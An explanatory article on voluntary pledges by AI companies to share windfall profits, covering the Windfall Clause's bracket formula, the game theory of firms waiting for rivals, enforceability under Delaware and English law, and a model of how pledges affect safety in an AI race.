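# Voluntary Pledges to Share AI Windfall Profits and the Problem of Waiting for Rivals

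## What a windfall pledge is and why firms wait for each other

A windfall pledge is a company's voluntary promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits it may one day earn, or part of the shares that entitle their owners to those profits. The idea comes from the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), where some economists think a handful of firms could earn more than any business has before. Windfall profits here are annual profits large enough to form a noticeable share of gross world product (GWP), the world's total economic output in a year. *The Windfall Clause* (O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a contract of this kind, with 1 percent of GWP as an indicative threshold. It put the 2018 profits of Apple, then the most profitable technology company, at about 0.06 percent. A firm that makes a windfall pledge is called a signatory, and the body that receives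 the money and passes it on is called a distributor.

A company writes its own pledge and can send the money across borders, whereas a government sets a tax, can compel payment, and spends most of the proceeds on its own citizens. Sending money abroad matters because the companies likely to earn windfall profits are in a few rich countries. One guess, in a 2023 Vox article, is that if the US Congress passed a comparable surtax on profits, at most 1 percent of the proceeds would go to poor people in other countries. Taxes have more democratic legitimacy and probably better compliance, as O'Keefe and colleagues concede, and no private contract can stop a state from levying one. Their main argument for pledges is that a worldwide tax on AI profits looks politically unachievable.

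In ordinary corporate giving, a board decides each year how much to give from money the company already has, and it can stop at any time. A typical large American company gives roughly 1 percent of its profits. A windfall pledge instead sets the share before the money exists. If the pledge covers only profits above some very high level, it costs the company almost nothing unless the windfall arrives.

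Firms have reason to pledge early, while they are unlikely to have to pay. Suppose a firm promises to give away 100 if it wins some future market. If its chance of winning is one in a hundred, the promise has an expected cost of 1 (the payment multiplied by its probability). Once the firm is sure to win, the same promise costs 100, and directors with a duty to their shareholders would struggle to justify signing it. The Vox article adds that a company already earning 1 percent of world output would have the money and political influence to defeat any plan to share those earnings. Signing early also benefits the firm, which can gain goodwill immediately, while any payments would be years away.

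But signing early puts a firm at a disadvantage, because while the race is undecided, it must still compete for funding and staff with firms that have promised nothing.

### What a lone signatory risks

A firm without a windfall pledge can offer higher returns on new capital than a firm with one, so investors should prefer it. This makes the firms most willing to share a windfall less likely to earn one. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this as a valid concern. They tentatively suggest paying the distributor in shares instead of cash, and letting the firm issue new shares with a better claim on the windfall than the distributor's.

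Larks (2020), a former equity analyst writing under a pseudonym, argued in a comment titled *The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms* that paying the pledge in shares instead of cash would not help. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by issuing shares, and a company that owes $1 billion in shares can cancel the effect by buying back the same amount. Investors pay for future cash flows, and the pledge takes a share of those either way. The firm could reassure new investors by exempting every share it issues after signing, but the pledge might then cover very little of the company. For example, three founders might sign before raising any money, sell exempt shares through several rounds of venture funding, pay their staff in exempt shares too, and go public with the pledge covering about 1 percent of the company.

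Employees who take part of their pay in shares face the same loss as investors, and a rival can offer them shares with no pledge attached. But a pledge could also help a firm recruit. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than firms with a poor one. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, about half of the employees pledge some of their own shares under a scheme in which the company matches the gift, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* (October 2026). This is weak evidence about other companies' staff, because Anthropic attracts employees who care about giving and rewards them for it. In 2023 it added three shares for every one donated.

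A signatory also cannot reinvest the money it gives away. Larks calculates that if a pledge takes half of pre-tax profit, an investment returning 20 percent yields only 5 percent after the pledge and a 25 percent corporate tax. That is probably less than the firm pays for its capital, so the firm drops the project. O'Keefe, answering readers of the forum post *FHI Report* (2020), agreed that a pledge would discourage innovation to some extent but argued that the benefits probably outweigh this. The loss does not fall only on the rich, because index funds and pension funds own large parts of these companies, as Larks points out in a later essay, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023).

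### What all of them gain

In return for these losses, a firm gets a calmer political climate. If a few firms grow enormously rich while many people lose their jobs, governments will face pressure to tax those firms punitively or seize them. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a pledge lowers that risk, particularly abroad, because a host country that nationalised a firm committed to worldwide sharing would anger every other country expecting a share.

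Some of this protection goes only to the firm that signs, but much of it probably extends to its rivals. Public anger tends to settle on "the AI companies" as a group, and a punitive tax law would cover all of them. A firm that refuses to sign is therefore a free rider, because it benefits from its rivals' pledges without making one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that there is no free riding where nobody contributes, because the good is never produced. An industry without any pledges may therefore contain no free riders, only firms that fear their rivals would free ride if they signed.

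This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all acted, but each has reason not to act alone. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) had already applied the concept to the safety of AI systems. Careful testing takes time and money. A company that cuts back on it to move faster improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals' places, which gives them a reason to cut back too. Once they all have, each is about where it was before, but with riskier products. The argument assumes at least a moderate advantage in being first, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that AI may not offer one. Windfall pledges have a similar structure, except that the signatory gives up future profit, and loses speed only if investors or staff actually go elsewhere.

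### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers and is far simpler than formal models of AI races. Two equally strong firms compete for a prize of 1,000. A firm that has signed the pledge gives away 100 if it wins.

If both firms sign, each has a 50 percent chance of keeping 900, so each expects 450. If neither signs, each loses 80 to public backlash and has a 50 percent chance of winning 1,000, so each expects 420. If only one signs, investors and staff drift to the other firm, the signer's chance of winning falls to 40 percent, and a milder backlash costs each firm 40. The signer then expects 320 (40 percent of 900, minus 40), and the refuser expects 560 (60 percent of 1,000, minus 40).

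| | Firm B signs | Firm B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A signs** | A 450, B 450 | A 320, B 560 |
| **Firm A refuses** | A 560, B 320 | A 420, B 420 |

If firm B signs, firm A gets 450 by signing and 560 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 320 by signing and 420 by refusing. A does better by refusing in both cases, and so does B, so both refuse and each gets 420, although each would get 450 if both signed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) defines by how each player ranks the outcomes: refusing alone is best, followed by joint cooperation, joint refusal, and cooperating alone.

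Almost all of the temptation to refuse comes from the shift in the odds when only one firm signs. If the odds stayed at 50 percent, the signer would expect 410 and the refuser 460, and signing would cost a firm just 10 whatever its rival did. The donation costs the signer 50 in expectation, but its signature saves each firm 40 in backlash. So the size of the promised donation may matter less than whether signing drives away capital and talent.

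Now suppose that customers, employees and officials punish a firm that refuses after its rival has signed, and that the lost reputation costs it 150. The sole refuser's payoff drops from 560 to 410, and nothing else in the table changes. A now does better by signing if B signs (450 against 410), but still does better by refusing if B refuses (420 against 320). Both signing and both refusing are now stable outcomes, because neither firm can do better by changing its choice alone. This is an assurance problem, the milder case in which each firm would pledge if it were sure the others would. Any penalty above 110 creates this problem.

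Being sure is still a demanding condition. Askell and colleagues give the general rule: a firm should cooperate when its expected payoff from cooperating, weighted by the probability *p* that the other cooperates, exceeds its expected payoff from refusing. With the penalty in place, firm A should sign if

450*p* + 320(1 − *p*) > 410*p* + 420(1 − *p*),

which works out to *p* greater than 5/7, or about 71 percent. A firm that is 70 percent confident in its rival will still refuse. Raise the penalty to 210 and the required confidence falls to 50 percent. The other levers are visible in the same inequality, and they match the factors that Askell and colleagues identify: more trust, a larger gain when all cooperate, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller reward for holding out, and a worse result when nobody cooperates.

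Firms could also make conditional pledges, which bind only if named rivals, or a minimum number of them, make the same pledge. If both firms in the example choose between a conditional pledge and a refusal, neither can end up signing alone, which rules out two of the outcomes in the table. A firm that offers the pledge gets 450 if its rival does the same and 420 if it does not, while a firm that refuses gets 420 regardless. A firm therefore loses nothing by offering and might gain 30, even without any penalty for refusing.

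The weakness of a conditional offer is that a firm can make it because it expects its rivals to decline, and still get credit for it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a firm is doing this. In July 2026, Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, relayed a report that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government 5 percent of the company under an arrangement in which other leading American developers would give the same. It was unclear whether they would agree.

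Competition law is a further obstacle. One reader in the *FHI Report* discussion suggested a "good cartel", in which firms sign on condition that others sign and so insure their shareholders against losing the race. O'Keefe replied that this might raise antitrust problems. A legal analysis, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, goes further and advises that neither a signatory nor an industry body should loudly champion the contract, to avoid breaking competition law. This advice is awkward because firms solve an assurance problem by telling each other what they will do.

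### Which game real firms are in

Askell and colleagues leave open whether an AI race produces a collective action problem, and how bad it would be. A lack of pledges in an industry does not settle the question, because joint refusal is stable with or without the penalty in the example. Firms might also not pledge because their managers think a windfall is too unlikely to bother about.

Rivals' responses provide much better evidence once one firm has bound itself in a way they believe. They still hold out in a prisoner's dilemma but follow in an assurance problem. A third possibility is the game that theorists call chicken. Suppose that in the original example (without the penalty) a total absence of pledges brought a backlash of 200 instead of 80. Joint refusal would then be worth 300, less than the 320 from signing alone, and each firm would want to sign only if it expected the other to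 refuse. Reassurance would backfire, because the more a firm trusted its rival to sign, the less reason it would have to sign itself. If one firm pledges and no rival follows, that fits chicken, but it also fits a prisoner's dilemma in which one firm's leaders care about something besides profit.

Anthropic may have started such a test. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that on October 18, 2026, while planning a stock market listing, the company committed 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund. The reported terms contain no condition about rivals. Competitors' next moves will be informative, but the test is imperfect because Anthropic is unusually mission-minded and pledged shares rather than a large claim on future profits.

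The numbers in the table can also be measured, at least roughly. For the odds of winning, one would compare signatories with similar non-signatories, before and after a pledge, on their cost of capital, how many job offers candidates accept, and how many employees leave. For the penalty for refusing, one would look for lost customers, staff petitions, or government contracts that go to signatories. For the free rider's share of the gain, one would check whether proposed taxes and seizure laws spare signatories or hit the whole industry. The number of firms also matters, because one refuser among six attracts little blame while the other five are also refusing. The penalty therefore probably falls only on the last few holdouts.

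Even good figures might mislead, since managers may not respond to payoffs alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "sucker effect", in which people refuse to contribute because they resent being taken advantage of, even when contributing would benefit them. But it also quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who observed that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, while a thousand cannot. Few firms have a serious chance of a windfall, so their situation is closer to that of the two neighbours.

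Even if all the firms signed, it would still be unclear who gets the money, what to do about recipients who live under repressive governments, and what would make firms keep their pledges once doing so became expensive.

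## The Windfall Clause of 2020

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he argued that people should build machines far more intelligent than themselves only for the benefit of all humanity. Bostrom wrote that a company could accept that principle and still make money by adopting a "windfall clause". Its shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and everything above that would go to all of humanity in equal shares. He expected the promise to cost a firm almost nothing, because any given firm was extremely unlikely to reach the ceiling. The Centre for the Governance of AI then developed the proposal, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Windfall clause*.

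Six researchers at that centre, then part of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the passage into a contract. They published a short paper in December 2019 and a full report in 2020. OpenAI helped fund the work, and the lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, listed an OpenAI email address. The contract is between a signatory and a distributor, and an appendix sketches three forms the distributor could take.

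### Six aims and four brackets

Bostrom's version would take every dollar above the ceiling, so a firm that reached it would have no financial reason to earn more. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a formula under which a signatory always gains by earning more and the amount owed never jumps suddenly, since a jump would tempt firms to hold their profits just below it. They call this incentive alignment. Their other aims include transparency, meaning that outsiders can easily check whether a firm has paid what it owes. Scale-sensitivity means that the amount owed depends on the size of the world economy, because a profit that looks astonishing today might look modest after decades of fast growth. Adequacy requires payments large enough to matter against the problems that AI causes, while competitiveness requires them to be small enough that signatories can still invest and keep up with firms that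 have not signed.

Under the sixth aim, pre-windfall commitment, a firm should start paying small amounts well before it earns a windfall. This lets the distributor practise while little is at stake. Early payments also help legally, because a firm that has paid for years will find it hard to argue that it never meant the contract to bind it.

The authors offer an illustrative formula that works like income tax brackets. Each rate applies only to the slice of profit within its bracket.

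| Profit as a share of GWP | Share of that slice the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 percent | 0 percent |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent |
| 10 to 100 percent | 50 percent |

Profit here means the total pre-tax income of the corporate group. A body such as the World Bank would supply the estimate of gross world product (GWP).

"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product (GWP) is projected to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion, which is 0.1 percent of GWP. It owes 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion for the year, just under 10 percent of its profit. The overall rate rises to about 18 percent for a firm earning 10 percent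 of GWP and 34 percent for one earning 20 percent.

Using profit before tax creates a problem at the top of this scale. Larks points out in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that American companies can normally deduct donations only up to 10 percent of their income, and that governments might raise corporate taxes sharply once one firm had earned a windfall. The tax and the pledge could then add up to more than the firm's profit. Defining profit as income after tax would avoid this. O'Keefe and colleagues instead suggest that an independent body could rule that a fair and well-designed global tax replaces some or all of the payment.

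### Companies already past the first threshold

*The Windfall Clause* found only one company whose profits exceeded 0.1 percent of gross world product (GWP), the state-owned oil producer Saudi Aramco. At least three technology companies have since passed that threshold, which is $120 billion if GWP is roughly $120 trillion.

Apple had pre-tax income of $123.1 billion in the nine months to June 2026 (Apple, *Q3 2026 Form 10-Q*, 2026) and operating income of $35.6 billion in the following quarter (Xinhua, *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4*, 2026), about $159 billion in total. Microsoft (2026) reported operating income of $155.2 billion for the year to June 2026. Its pre-tax profit was probably higher, because it also made gains on its investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made $132.2 billion after tax in 2025 (Verdict, *Alphabet Q4 2025 results*),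 so its pre-tax profit must have been larger.

| Company | Profit used here | Share of GWP | Payment due for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | about $159 billion | 0.13 percent | about $390 million |
| Microsoft | at least $155 billion | 0.13 percent | at least $350 million |
| Alphabet | at least $132 billion | 0.11 percent | at least $120 million |

The estimate of gross world product has little effect on the two largest bills, since each extra trillion dollars lowers a bill by only $10 million. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is probably above the threshold as well.

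These payments would be small. Apple's would be about a quarter of one percent of its profit, a smaller share than a typical large American company already gives to charity. All three companies' profits are also far below the windfall threshold of 1 percent of GWP, or $1.2 trillion, which is more than seven times Apple's profit.

Much of this money has little to do with AI. In their 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without fundamental breakthroughs in AI, but the brackets count profit from any source. This makes the formula easy to check, since nobody has to decide which part of Apple's income comes from AI. It also means the first firms to pay would be large, established companies selling phones, software and advertising. O'Keefe and colleagues think a firm is unlikely to jump straight from the first bracket to the third, so it would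 have years of practice with small payments. This may not hold for a young AI developer that makes losses until shortly before its windfall.

### What the promise costs on the day of signing

To estimate the cost of signing in 2019, O’Keefe and colleagues suppose that a firm has a 1 percent chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060, and that it would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. They reduce each future payment by 10 percent for every year of waiting, because money due later is worth less today. They chose 10 percent because it is roughly what internet software firms pay for their capital. The first payment is 41 years away, so the value of all the payments, in billions of dollars, is

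488.12 × (0.9⁴¹ + 0.9⁴² + 0.9⁴³ + …) = 488.12 × 0.9⁴¹ ÷ 0.1 ≈ 64.9.

Multiplying $64.9 billion by the 1 percent chance gives an expected cost of about $649 million. For comparison, the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave about $414 million that year, also in 2010 dollars.

*The Windfall Clause* discounts by multiplying by 0.9 for each year, whereas a 10 percent cost of capital normally means dividing by 1.1. This makes the promise look somewhat cheaper than the usual method would, which gives about $1.08 billion. That is still a manageable sum for a large technology company, and the estimate is rough anyway.

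The expected cost rises in proportion to the chance of a windfall, and also rises as the windfall gets closer. The table below uses the paper's method and yearly payment, and changes only the chance and the waiting time.

| Chance of the windfall | 41 years away | 20 years away | 10 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $0.65 billion | $5.9 billion | $17 billion |
| 10 percent | $6.5 billion | $59 billion | $170 billion |
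| 50 percent | $32 billion | $297 billion | $851 billion |
| 100 percent | $65 billion | $593 billion | $1,702 billion |

If a firm goes from a 1 percent chance of windfall profits in 41 years to a 10 percent chance in 10 years, its cost of signing rises about 260-fold. *The Windfall Clause* calls the project time-sensitive for this reason.

The promise, however, costs the same share of the windfall at every point in the table, just under 10 percent of the $5 trillion. A diversified company in 2019 could ignore this because a remote AI windfall made up very little of its value. A start-up whose investors are paying mainly for the chance of an enormous AI profit would give up close to a tenth of its value by signing, even if that chance were small.

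### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing the clause would bring a firm goodwill, easier recruitment and protection from hostile governments. They add that even if the benefits and costs were equal in size, the firm would still gain because the benefits come before the costs.

*The Windfall Clause* also argues that a firm should compare the pledge with the heavy taxes or seizure that a windfall might otherwise bring, which could cost more. If the pledge replaced such a tax, the firm would get credit for generosity at no extra cost. But the firm cannot be sure that it would, because no government would be a party to the contract.

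*The Windfall Clause* gives a historical example of a company trying to buy this kind of protection. The mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits in the Belgian Congo from uranium for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to how much the company had earned. A large gift can therefore draw attention to a firm's profits even when the firm offers it to ease political pressure over them.

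The Clause could draw similar attention, because a firm that signs might seem to be announcing that it expects to become colossal. That would invite ridicule from some people and scrutiny from politicians. *The Windfall Clause* replies that signing should suggest the opposite, since directors have a duty to shareholders and should be more willing to sign when they think a windfall is unlikely. This is logical, but it weakens the case for goodwill, because customers and employees have less reason to admire a signature if it shows that the directors do not expect to pay.

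Most of the evidence for goodwill comes from ordinary corporate giving, in which people can see the money being spent. *The Windfall Clause* cites studies linking such giving to better financial results and harder-working staff. It also mentions the "5 percent club", an informal group of leading American firms that gave 5 percent of their pre-tax earnings to charity in the 1960s and 1970s. The club is good evidence that large companies will make generous promises together, but its members were paying out every year. It is unclear whether a firm can earn similar goodwill with a promise that will probably never cost it anything.

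### Whether paying in shares keeps investors

To stop investors from preferring firms that have not signed, "The Windfall Clause" tentatively suggests paying the distributor in shares that rank below those sold to new investors. The distributor could hold contingent convertible bonds, which would turn into shares only if the firm earned a windfall. New investors would buy preferred shares, which would give them their part of the windfall before the distributor is paid.

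The $5 trillion example can test this reply. Suppose investors will fund a firm early on in return for a tenth of any windfall, or $500 billion a year. A firm that has not signed sells them 10 percent of its shares. A signatory that owes its pledge in cash has $4,512 billion left to divide, so it must sell them about 11.1 percent to give them the same amount. Its founders keep $4,012 billion.

If the signatory sells preferred shares instead, the investors collect their $500 billion first, the distributor gets $488 billion, and the founders again keep $4,012 billion. The preferred shares make no difference, because in both cases the new investors get what they asked for and the founders bear the whole cost of the pledge. The founders of a rival that has not signed would keep $4,500 billion.

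Giving new investors seniority over the windfall distributor does little because seniority matters mainly when a company cannot pay everyone. A bankrupt firm has no windfall and owes the distributor nothing, so new investors already come ahead of the distributor in that case.

The founders can do better only if the distributor gets less, as happens when the firm exempts the shares it issues after signing.

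O'Keefe later said that the best option was probably for the firm to issue "low-value super-junior equity" when it signed and place it in a trust. These shares would pay out only after everyone else had received a great deal. The distributor would own something from the start, which should make the pledge harder to cancel. But if the shares pay only in a windfall, new investors will still deduct that future payment from the price they offer. Ordinary shares would avoid this, because each later sale of new shares would shrink the distributor's portion along with the founders'. However, the firm would then be giving away real value immediately, which the Clause was designed to avoid.

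The objection therefore still holds, though the handicap in this example is modest, since the signatory sells 11.1 percent of itself instead of 10. It would be larger for a firm expected to earn 20 percent of world output, and negligible for one whose investors hardly think about a windfall. The paper says the Clause may not be worth pursuing if it would unavoidably create perverse incentives.

### Whether directors may sign

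Directors must act in the interests of the corporation, so a shareholder might sue them for promising to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on the law of Delaware, where a large share of major American companies are incorporated. Its courts apply the business judgment rule, under which judges largely defer to directors' decisions, even when the expected benefit is intangible or uncertain.

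Delaware courts also require a corporate gift to be reasonable in size. They take guidance from the federal tax code, which lets a company deduct donations of up to 10 percent of its taxable income. In the one Delaware case on this question, *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the parties disagreed about whether gifts to a museum were 7 percent of the company's net income or 15 to 17 percent, and the court approved the gifts without settling the question. By this standard, the payment in the paper's example, at just under 10 percent of profit, might pass even after the windfall had arrived, but the 34 percent owed by a firm earning a fifth of world output probably would not.

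*The Windfall Clause* argues mainly that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the firm made it. It compares the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005. Earlier that year the company had been valued at about $100 million. The options were probably reasonable when Facebook granted them, even though he later exercised them for a gain of more than $5.3 billion before tax, which would have been an absurd salary for a company of that size. By the same reasoning, a pledge with an expected cost of a few hundred million dollars should pass the court's review.

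*The Windfall Clause* acknowledges that it might be lawful to sign the contract but unlawful to carry it out. It argues that this reading is wrong, because directors constantly make sensible bets that turn out badly, and the law does not require them to break the resulting contracts. It also argues that a Delaware court would refuse to block the payment, since judges rarely take away an innocent third party's contractual rights. When shareholders challenged the sale of the energy company El Paso, the court thought they would probably win their argument and suffer irreparable harm, but it refused the order they wanted because the order would have imposed new terms on the buyer.

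"The Windfall Clause" predicts that courts will treat the pledge as binding. American judges generally enforce promises to charities, even when the charity has promised nothing in return. California and New York require the charity to have acted in reliance on the promise, but setting up a distributor should meet that requirement. No court has yet considered such a contract, and the paper says a court might be unusually willing to depart from precedent in such a novel case.

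### Ways out of a binding contract

A signatory could try to earn its windfall through a subsidiary or sister company that had not signed. The clause would prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the whole group's profits. A signatory also could not avoid its obligation by paying out the money as dividends first, because a company may pay dividends only from what remains after its liabilities.

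A firm could also reduce what it owes in a less obvious way, by shifting profits between years. Under the illustrative brackets, a firm that earns 1.5 percent of GWP one year and 0.5 percent the next owes a total of 0.113 percent of GWP. If its accountants can spread the same profit evenly, so that it reports 1 percent each year, it owes a total of 0.018 percent. With GWP at $120 trillion, this saves the firm about $114 billion. Basing the obligation on profits averaged over several years would reduce the incentive to do this.

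Selling the AI system to a firm outside the contract is harder to prevent, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that such a sale would not benefit shareholders. Suppose the system is worth $3 trillion, of which shareholders would keep $1 trillion and the distributor would receive $2 trillion. The owner should still refuse any price below $3 trillion, because the sale price counts as profit and the pledge applies to it.

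This works if everyone knows what the system is worth. But suppose the owner sells it early for $300 billion, when buyers still doubt its potential. With no other profit that year and GWP at $120 trillion, the owner owes 1 percent of $180 billion, or $1.8 billion. The buyer has made no pledge and can keep the trillions the system later earns. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, by the law student John Bridge, describes a version in which the original shareholders lose nothing by selling early. The buyer pays in its own shares, and the selling company passes these on to its shareholders, who still own part of the system but are now free of the pledge.

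*The Windfall Clause* also accepts that a firm with a windfall would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. The firm could outspend anyone who sued it, search for loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges. The paper suggests choosing courts with a wide reach, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court. These measures would help little if the firm could ignore a judgment, and the paper concedes that the rule of law depends on far more than the wording of a contract.

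Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, estimated this imbalance in 2020. A firm with $11 trillion in annual profit, he wrote, could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the pledge for a single year. The people drafting the contract have to anticipate that legal challenge decades earlier, with perhaps $10 million, so the firm could outspend them by a million to one. Leike found no lawsuit with a ratio close to that. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars suing two activists, who spent about £30,000 of their own over ten years, a ratio of less than a thousand to one.

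Leike called his figures made up, and $10 trillion is too high for the 2020 brackets. It fits Bostrom's version, where the firm gives away everything above the first trillion. Under the brackets, with GWP at $120 trillion, the firm would owe about $2 trillion, and spending more than that to avoid paying would make no sense. Even so, the firm could outspend the distributor 200,000 to one. A better reply, which O'Keefe accepted, is that legal spending has diminishing returns. Once a firm has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence, another billion dollars will rarely change a judge's mind, so the distributor needs only enough money for a first-rate case. But more money can still help a firm find loopholes, and Leike's argument is strongest there, because the drafters cannot go back and rewrite the contract.

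### Breaking the promise before the windfall

Bridge raises a more basic problem, which remains even if the judges are honest and both sides have good lawyers. The usual remedy for breach of contract in England is money, and the court tries to put the injured party where it would have been if the contract had been kept. If the loss depends on something that may never happen, the court estimates the chance, but it awards nothing if it considers that chance "remote speculation".

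If a firm has already earned its windfall and refuses to pay, the distributor can point to the profit in the accounts. The distributor has a much weaker case if the firm breaks the contract several years earlier, for instance by secretly selling its most promising system, because it must then persuade a judge that the system had a real chance of earning more than 1 percent of world output. The firm will deny this, and it holds most of the evidence.

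The table of expected costs shows how much a firm could gain by breaking its promise. If its managers privately see a 50 percent chance of a windfall in ten years, keeping the promise has an expected cost of $851 billion. Damages for breaking it would be about $17 billion if a judge puts the chance at 1 percent, and zero if the judge finds the windfall too speculative. Even with legal fees and a damaged reputation, many managers would choose to break the contract, which economists call efficient breach.

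This problem comes from the same low expected cost that makes the Clause attractive to sign. Directors can defend signing because the promise costs little once it is discounted by the chance that the company will have to pay. A court that discounts the distributor's loss in the same way will find the loss small.

A court can also order a firm to keep its promise, a remedy called specific performance. Bridge doubts this would help in the most important cases. English judges usually refuse such an order when money seems an adequate remedy, and they will not use one to undo a sale to a buyer who acted in good faith. The distributor would have to prove that the buyer knew, or should have known, that the sale was a way to evade the pledge.

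He considers several ways to fix the problem. The contract could send disputes about the chance of a windfall to a panel of experts, but the firm would push for sceptics on the panel, and experts disagree widely about AI. The contract could also state that both sides regard a windfall as a realistic possibility, which the firm could not later deny. But a judge might strike out that statement as a penalty, because it could lead to an enormous award for the loss of something that would probably never have existed.

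Two other changes look more useful. The firm could agree to notify the distributor before it sells or licenses any important AI system, so that the distributor could ask a court to stop the deal in time. The firm could also promise a special class of shares instead of cash. This would do little to keep investors, but it may make the promise easier to enforce, because a judge is more likely to order the firm to hand over shares that nobody can buy elsewhere.

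Competition law could also give a signatory a way out of its pledge. Bridge thinks the British regulator is unlikely to object to widely publicised pledges, but if it did, English courts would treat them all as void. A firm that had just earned a windfall would have a strong motive to argue for that result.

Bridge's analysis covers English law, and he recommends checking it with an experienced barrister. He expects the same difficulty in other countries with English-style legal systems, because their rules on damages are broadly similar. American law is somewhat more favourable to a distributor on one point, because it reads a duty of good faith into every contract, which English courts have traditionally resisted doing. But the distributor would still have to show what an unfinished AI system was worth.

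No company appears to have signed the Windfall Clause. In 2023 Larks knew of no firm that had made such a promise and backed it with a legally binding trust. OpenAI had by then capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their stake, which O'Keefe and colleagues list as a possible variant of the clause. Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet would have owed nothing in their first year if they had signed in 2020, but would owe more than $800 million between them if they signed now.

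## A model of which firms would sign during an AI race

No company has signed the Windfall Clause, so most of the evidence about who would sign it comes from theory. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked whether firms racing to build a very powerful AI system would agree to a pledge. The two-firm example in the first section treated the race as harmless, but in this model firms also choose how careful to be, and a careless winner can cause a disaster that leaves nothing for anyone. In the model, firms often gain by joining, and they gain most when the race is most dangerous. This result depends heavily on how much firms value the money they give away.

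### The race without a pledge

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already described the underlying race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of *n* firms has a skill level *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a firm down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the firm with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If *μ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a firm gains little by cutting safety.

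A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity, *e*, measures how bad it is for a firm when a rival wins safely. It runs from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The word suggests hatred, but a high *e* may only mean that the first firm takes most of the market. If *s* is the winner's safety level, the expected payoffs are

winner: *s*

loser: (1 − *e*)*s*

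Suppose the firms know each other's skill, and the leader's skill exceeds the second firm's by Δ. To overtake, the second firm must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then roughly its payoff. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It is indifferent between the two when

*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1, without tempting the second firm to overtake. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. At the same level of enmity, a lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety.

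Averaging over all the skill levels the firms might have gives the overall risk. When *μ* is at least as large as *e*, it is

risk = 1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ].

Bova and colleagues use two firms with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 0.5 as their typical case, which they consider neither especially safe nor especially dangerous. The risk is then 1 − 1.333 + 0.5625, or about 23 percent. Average safety is 0.771, and each firm wins half the time, so each expects 0.771 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5) = 0.578.

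### What a promised donation changes

Now suppose the winner must give a share *τ* of the prize to good causes. Firms may care about those causes to some extent, and Bova and colleagues measure this with a second number, donation enmity, written *d* below. If *d* is 0, a firm likes a donated dollar as much as one it keeps. If *d* is 1, the donated dollar is worth nothing to it. A firm with *d* = 0.2 values it at 80 cents. The payoffs become

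winner: (1 − *τd*)*s*

loser: [(1 − *τ*)(1 − *e*) + *τ*(1 − *d*)]*s*

The loser's payoff has two parts, one from the money the winner keeps and one from the money it gives away. Winner and loser value the donated part equally, so the pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing. The effect on behaviour is the same as if enmity had fallen from *e* to

*e*′ = *e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*).

The pledge raises the leader's safety level from Δ/*e* to Δ/*e*′, again capped at 1. If the firms pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 goes from a safety level of 0.6 to 1, which is complete safety. The pledge makes the race safer whenever *d* is below 1 and the race is not already fully safe.

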